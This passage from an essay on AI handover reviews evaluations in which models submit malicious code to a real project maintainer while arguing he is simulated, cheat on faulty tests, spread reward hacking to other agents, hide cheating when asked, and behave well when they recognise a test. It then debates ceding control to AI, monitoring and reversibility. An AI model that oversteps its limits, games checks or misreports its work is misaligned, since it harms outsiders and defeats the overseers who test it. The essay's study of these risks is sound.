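Perhaps the model didn't realise that the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the run in a simulation and stopping it just before the model submitted the code. Models working on long tasks keep summaries of their progress. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real human with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether attacking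 would be acceptable.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it simply continued its work, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed DO NOT ATTACK reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. A plain prohibition worked much better than evidence that someone would get hurt. This is a problem for a constitution that relies mainly on judgement, and it supports including a few fixed prohibitions.

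Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", tending to reach whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI too, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Anthropic's researchers suggest that "momentum" explains why the model persisted. They propose that it took its own notes and earlier actions as a sign that its approach was permitted (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*). Both explanations could be true.

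Humans also fail to act on what they know. Brown, the historian of abolition, does so when he eats meat, but he admits it, whereas Mythos 5 often argued that its victim didn't exist.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting with notes on failed attempts. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reasons it gave when it did not.

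| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
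| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for very different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it predicted that an attack wouldn't work, so a more capable model with the same values might well attack. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs its output described the results it was getting as fabricated.

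### What more training can do

Developers keep training their models, so a model with good values today might not have them next year. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. Afterwards, about a fifth of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were hostile or harmful, and it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. So the model seems to have learned something like malice from the original examples, as well as a habit of writing bad code.

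Later work found similar effects from training closer to ordinary practice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on tests also began to misbehave elsewhere. Developers can partly prevent this by wording the training instructions so that the cheating no longer counts as disobedience. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment. A model's values may therefore be easy to damage, but also easy to repair if someone notices the damage and can still retrain the model.

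Some changes are harder to notice. In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually a program, scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model whose goal is to do what they intend will behave the same as a model whose goal is a high score.

To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other said that the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders prefer finishing the task at all costs. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. If a model cares about what its developers want, it should follow their preference even after learning that the grader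 rewards the opposite.

The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run. Neither version had safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
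| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it expected honesty to score well, so an ordinary honesty test might have made training look successful. Højmark and colleagues also compared an open model with a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests. The cheating version shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

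An AI successor that held most of the power would have no grader. Seeking a high score would then no longer keep its behaviour in line with what anyone intended, and nobody knows what it would do instead.

### How cheating spreads

A civilisation run by AI systems would contain many of them, and people often behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on group behaviour with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to either report the fault or submit work that would fail the test.

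In the main model tested, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 who weren't told this.

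Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows other agents a method, and that an accepted cheat also gives them permission.

These agents may have picked up a temporary habit rather than new values, because the experiments didn't alter the models themselves. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When these networks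 moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Honest agents could also limit the spread of cheating by speaking up. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 out of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after a second warning. Once the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82 per cent of agents ignored warnings, compared with 20 per cent when nobody had ruled on it. Gregory of Nyssa had a similar problem when he condemned slavery, which was already an accepted practice. If AI systems are to keep correcting their values, they may need protected ways to object before a bad practice becomes official.

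All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is therefore unclear how often this would happen in ordinary work, or whether something worse than cheating would spread the same way.

### Are newer models better?

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently from most of the models in these studies. It never attacked an outsider in AISI's simulated exercises, and in Vaid's experiments it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other results are also encouraging. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. After finding four incidents in which models reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude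 review 9.2 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The record isn't uniformly good, however. In July 2026, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

There is also a dispute about why newer Claude models attack less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. In 2 per cent of AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning whether it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic's later models did this much more often.

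Passing a test of values is much weaker evidence that a model has good values when models are good at detecting tests. Suppose a model is equally likely to have good or bad values, a good model always passes, and a bad model passes only when it detects the test. If a bad model detects the test 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is good from 50 to 91 per cent. If it detects the test 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance to only 53 per cent.

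The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model might attack only because it has correctly worked out that nobody real is involved. But Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated during the original incident, although the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

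### Successors with real power

All of these experiments put models in situations where humans held nearly all the power. A good successor would have to behave well without human supervision, and for far longer than any test. Even a model that commits no attacks in 300 independent runs could have a true attack rate as high as about 1 in 100, which would be unacceptable in a ruler.

An AI that inherited the future would also face choices that no test has offered. Scott Alexander compares value systems to train lines that share their early stops and later diverge. Leaving a stranger's software alone is like one of those early stops, because AIs with very different values could all choose to do it. An AI that passed every such test might still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless, and one that failed some of them might turn out to be kind once it was more capable and less prone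 to self-deception.

The trends are also inconclusive. In AISI's exercises, attack rates fell sharply in the Claude models released after Mythos 5, but among OpenAI's models they rose from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

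People who favour an eventual handover can fairly reply that they have much better systems in mind, but they would still need evidence that those systems were better. The most convincing evidence would be cases where a system could have gained by behaving badly, didn't think anyone was checking, and behaved well anyway. UK AISI already considers it much harder to test what models will do than what they can do, and such cases will become harder to arrange as models get better at recognising tests.

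## Should people hand control to an AI they judge to be good?

If evidence convinced people that a particular AI would run the world well, the three accounts would still imply different choices. On the lineage account, people should keep control whatever the evidence. On the value account, they should let the AI rule if it would do better than humans. On the process account, the answer depends on whether anyone could still object afterwards and be heard.

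### Handover and successionism

In a handover, humans live on but no longer have the final say. *Successionism*, by contrast, is the view that AI should replace humans altogether. The journalist Sigal Samuel describes successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would give it the world even if humans went extinct. Some find this prospect inspiring. The essayist Ginevra Davis compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do.

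Critics often attack successionism and handover together, but the blogger Scott Alexander separated them in an October 2026 essay, *Against Against Handover*. According to the summary in Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism, at least if it means trampling on human interests. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think that aligned AI systems in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible.

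| | Lineage account | Value account | Process account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI replaces humans** | Refuse, unless the AI counts as a descendant | Accept if the AI's future would be better | Accept only if the AI would keep testing its values |
| **Humans live on, but AI has the final say** | Refuse | Accept if the AI would decide better than humans | Accept only if others could still challenge its decisions |
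| **Humans have the final say, but AI does most of the work** | Accept | Accept if humans would decide at least as well | Accept if dissent remains safe |

Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that successionism isn't the only view that ends with no humans. Many people who want AI to be aligned hope it will let them merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. The resulting *posthumans* would continue our lineage, unlike a newly designed AI. But Torres expects biological humans to die out either way, because posthumans who ran everything would have no use for humans and would want the resources humans use for something else. Torres considers it "totally implausible" that humans and posthumans would coexist, as some people hope.

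This is a serious problem for the lineage account, which would count such a future as a success. It is weaker as a prediction, because it depends on powerful beings keeping only what is useful to them. But people look after parents who will never work again, and governments protect rare orchids. Humans could also live comfortably on a tiny fraction of the solar system's energy. Human survival would therefore depend on what the posthumans cared about, and Torres is right that common ancestry wouldn't guarantee that they cared about us.

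### The case for letting AI decide

Supporters of handing control to AI often start with the example of self-driving cars, according to Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, or not at all. Similarly, they say, if AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational and perhaps wrong.

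One can extend this argument to the state. Courts settle disputes, tax offices collect money and inspectors check restaurants. People mostly want these services to be fair, quick and cheap, and don't value having a human tax inspector for its own sake. If an AI provided every such service better, a government that kept its human staff would be serving people worse than it could, like a hospital that kept a clumsy surgeon.

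But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. Everyone also agrees that fewer crashes are better, and engineers can count them over millions of journeys. Governments must choose aims, such as how much freedom to give up for safety, and people disagree about what would count as success. We also have only one world in which to test a world government. So the comparison supports letting AI carry out many decisions, but gives much less support to letting it choose the aims.

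How much an AI would decide depends on the kind of handover. Parekh lists five arrangements from Alexander's essay: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and several times removed elected governments, so a Kemalist AI would presumably leave politics to humans unless they broke certain basic principles. Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" for a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. A president or a parliament does far more, but usually shares power with other institutions or has to seek re-election.

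"God" is the extreme case. If people built a godlike AI and could "determine to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks he favours this arrangement, though she isn't certain she has understood him correctly.

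Most objections to handover apply fully only to "God". A night-watchman AI that stopped wars and murders would leave people to decide nearly everything else, including what to teach their children and how to share out their wealth. But it would still need enough power to defeat any army, and nobody could force it to stay in that limited role.

### Ten years to get ready

Teslo thinks the most concrete account of handover is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Its authors call it "Plan A" because it describes what they think should happen, not what they expect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also presents it as a wish list.

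In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Any handover would then follow ten extra years of preparation, whereas the winner of a race could immediately tell the AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

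This is roughly the earlier argument for option value with a timetable added. Its weakness is that people may not be ready by the date it sets. If they still couldn't tell a good AI from a bad one in 2040, they would have the same reasons to wait as in 2030, but computers would probably be cheaper and a secret AI project easier to hide.

### Living under a kind ruler

Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay. Someone building AI at one of the large companies had told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option after superintelligence and thought it still much better than everyone dying.

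She found such remarks common, and thinks even the happy version sounds close to a dystopia. People would live in comfort, but in a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide". She can't see what democracy would mean there, or how people whose work nobody needed would remain useful to one another. She told a reporter that technology has usually been promoted as a way to give people more power over their lives, whereas the stated aim is now to reduce human agency.

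A supporter of handover could answer that if self-determination is valuable, a fully aligned AI would leave people plenty of it. It might run the hospitals and let people vote on everything else, or even refuse to rule.

If people handed control to a good AI, they would govern themselves only for as long as it let them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master isn't free, even if the master never interferes, because the master could. On this view, people would lack freedom under even the best possible AI, much as they would under Bernard Williams's benevolent aliens.

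If Pettit is right, people would lose something important by handing over control, though the benefits could outweigh the loss. Most people today already live under powers they can't resist, and one voter among a hundred million has almost no say in what a government does. A peasant who had lost three children to cholera might gladly give up so little influence for a cure. Handover would mainly take away people's collective power to throw out a ruler, which is worth most when the ruler turns out to be bad.

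Some of what people fear losing would disappear even if they never handed control to an AI. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, an essay written partly in reaction to Alexander's, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had never run the game, but had a new world record after a couple of days of prompts. Anyone who had spent years on that record might feel robbed, even though Claude had been given control of nothing beyond the game. People who want their own efforts to matter therefore have to worry about ordinary automation as well as about who governs.

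### What Dario Amodei denied

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that executives at rival AI companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources said some employees had come to agree that people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems once it is safe to do so. She also cited an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

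Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He argued that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, reasoning that even if one ruler could decide faster than a parliament, that wouldn't justify giving up self-government.

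Amodei also distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks the second is often clearly desirable and will save many lives. But he would consider slowing or stopping it in some cases, such as when AI develops more powerful AI with too little supervision (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

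Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing, and from the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders, that he supports handover. These leaders may include co-founder Tom Brown, who, according to Parekh, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

Amodei's earlier remarks only partly fit his distinction between giving AI tasks and letting it govern. In February 2026, he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That fits the distinction, since a surgical robot performs a task without governing anyone. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. But in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems share out resources according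 to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Deciding who gets what is much of what people elect governments to do, so it is hard to call this a task. Amodei offered it as one possibility, however, and added that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post didn't address his previous remarks.

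In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. The closest thing to a contradiction he found was the 2023 slide, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval. He also thought Axios had framed the issue uncharitably, since everyone who uses an AI coding assistant already lets it make some decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

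Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should be "okay with" one. Amodei accused unnamed executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only a week earlier, so neither he nor his rivals had much to gain from telling voters and investors that machines should rule. Their statements are better evidence of what they think the public wants to hear than of what they would do with a superintelligent AI.

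### How many people want this?

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the handover view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She bases this on conversations, not a survey, and the estimate seems to include people who are merely resigned to a handover, like the man who told her it wasn't his preferred outcome. Connor Williams has already restated the figure more strongly, as the share of the community that "supports" handover.

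Being resigned to AI taking control is very different from supporting it. Dean Ball, who leads a team on long-term strategy at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that this consensus exists because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. Ball wants people to reject it. He later published his lecture on the subject as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, denies holding any such view.

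If Ball is right, many people expect a handover only because they think everyone else will bring one about, and they might gladly join an agreement to prevent it. Teslo met people in the industry who wanted some outside force to stop them because they felt unable to stop on their own.

Williams also calls handover "extremely unpopular" with the general public. That is probably true, but the polls Newsweek cited during the dispute didn't measure support for handover. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from 2026, 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. A November survey by USC Annenberg found broad support for more oversight of AI. Someone could oppose a local data centre and still prefer an AI judge to a human one. A useful poll would have to describe particular arrangements, because people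 who reject "God" might accept a night watchman.

### Can anyone check beforehand?

Alexander's proposal depends on people making sure that the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo asks how they could ever do that. Tests of current models give little reassurance, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

Even if researchers could read an AI's values directly, they would still need to know whether those values were good. A Catholic and a total utilitarian could both understand the same complete list of values and reach opposite verdicts. So "our own satisfaction" has to mean the satisfaction of particular people. If those people were the AI's developers, everyone else would be trusting the developers' morals as well as their engineering.

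Several companies and governments may make this judgement separately. If ten of them each have a bad AI that looks good, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being fooled into handing over power, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The first to hand over power will tend to be the one with the lowest standards or the greatest fear of losing a race.

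Requiring all ten to agree would reverse the problem. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were fooled would be tiny, but a single stubborn member could block even a very good AI for ever. Blocking a good AI seems the better mistake to risk when people can't undo the decision. In practice, the ten would probably rely on the same tests, so they could all be fooled in the same way, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

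### Could people take control back?

People could be much less sure that an AI is good before handing it control if they could later reverse the decision. Some of the five arrangements sound as though they would allow this. For example, a President Claude might serve for four years and then face an election.

Whether people could reverse the handover depends partly on whether the AI is good. A good AI would probably give power back if people clearly asked for it, but a bad one would refuse. So an AI's promise to step down protects people who handed power to a good AI and then changed their minds, but not the people who need protection because they misjudged the AI.

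An AI's promise to give up power protects people only if someone other than the AI can enforce it. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and the limit held for about three centuries. Then Sulla and Caesar took the office with armies personally loyal to them, and neither accepted the limit. Humans could keep the ability to remove an AI president if they kept command of the police, the army and the power stations, and if none of these ran on copies of the president.

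In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (TIME, 2026), Will Marshall warns that "key decision-making across global society" could soon pass from humans to machines. Sovereignty traditionally means final authority, so a sovereign can delegate almost any decision and remain sovereign if it can take the decision back. A king who lets ministers write every law is still king if he can dismiss them, but he will have trouble knowing when to do so if he has forgotten how to read.

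Humans could lose the ability to govern in much the same way. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run the world will have become too complicated. People could still legally switch those systems off, but they might starve if they did. A country could test how much it depends on AI by running some of its services without it for a week each year.

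People might also pass the point of no return without deciding to. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has warned about a handoff inside AI companies and wants governments to require reports on how much of their work these companies have automated. An OpenAI employee known as roon observed that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but organisations that hand more over to machines have tended to do best. A company can still reverse each step, but it may lose to its rivals if it does.

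### Who may consent for everyone?

It isn't clear who could agree to hand control of the future to an AI, because nobody owns the future the way a patient who agrees to an operation owns her body. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into plans for handover. The people she met were mostly employees of a few companies in one city.

A worldwide vote on whether to hand control to an AI would meet Amodei's demand for a legitimate democratic process, but it could clash with his demand for self-determination, because a majority might vote to end self-government. In 1852, French voters approved the return of the Empire, officially by about 97 per cent to 3. The vote was not free by modern standards, but Napoleon III had wide support. He ruled until 1870, when he lost a war with Prussia and France became a republic again. People who voted to be ruled by a superintelligent AI could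 not count on an outside power to defeat it.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because we respect his choices for the sake of his freedom, and this choice would end it. The same reasoning would forbid a people from voting away all its future votes. It is less persuasive against handing over limited control. People already let independent central banks set interest rates and courts overrule parliaments, and they generally remain free because they can change the laws that gave these bodies their power.

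A permanent handover would also need consent from people who can't vote yet. Every constitution binds children who never agreed to it, and few people think this makes constitutions illegitimate, but those children can amend a constitution when they grow up. They couldn't reverse a permanent handover, so one generation's consent supports only arrangements that the next can end. This brings back the problem of enforcement.

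Keeping humans in charge doesn't rest on universal consent either. Nobody asked the world's population whether companies should try to build superintelligence. If handing over control needs everyone's agreement, creating the machine that makes a handover likely would seem to need it too. People dying of diseases that an AI ruler could cure might also reasonably object to the healthy having a veto. Local experiments would avoid some of this conflict. A city could let an AI run its government, while people who disliked the idea moved elsewhere and other cities watched the results. But this works only for powers that a city has, and nobody can move away from a decision about who controls the world's weapons.

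### Is there a better plan?

Mowshowitz dislikes the idea of handing control to AI, but he thinks every alternative he knows of is either worse or "severely unstable", except not building superintelligent AI at all. He thinks most company leaders know that people don't want a handover, and that they talk about doing "something democratic" in the hope that somebody, perhaps helped by wiser AI systems, will eventually work out the details.

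His main example is a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, who wants people to keep control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and stop them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks the present path leads quickly to a loss of control. Barak's plan would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. If humans can't follow what the monitoring systems are doing, they will have to trust those systems, which already hands over a kind of control.

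OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, gives human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit might let humans keep understanding and overruling their machines. But any company or country that secretly exceeded it would gain an enormous advantage, so enforcing the limit would require inspections nearly as strict as those for a ban.

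A ban isn't obviously stable either. If it had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but only about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. With a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, its chance of lasting a century would be about 61 per cent. Mowshowitz's claim is therefore plausible for the next decade or two, which may be long enough to learn how to test an AI's values. It is much less plausible as a permanent answer, unless governments keep lowering the risk even as hardware becomes cheaper.

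Mowshowitz may also leave out options between banning superintelligence and obeying it. People could build systems that are better than humans at particular jobs, such as designing drugs or checking treaties, and keep them from gaining general power. Competition might erode either this arrangement or a ban. But people could lift either restraint if they came to regret it, though that would be too late for anyone who had died of a disease that a superintelligent AI would have cured.
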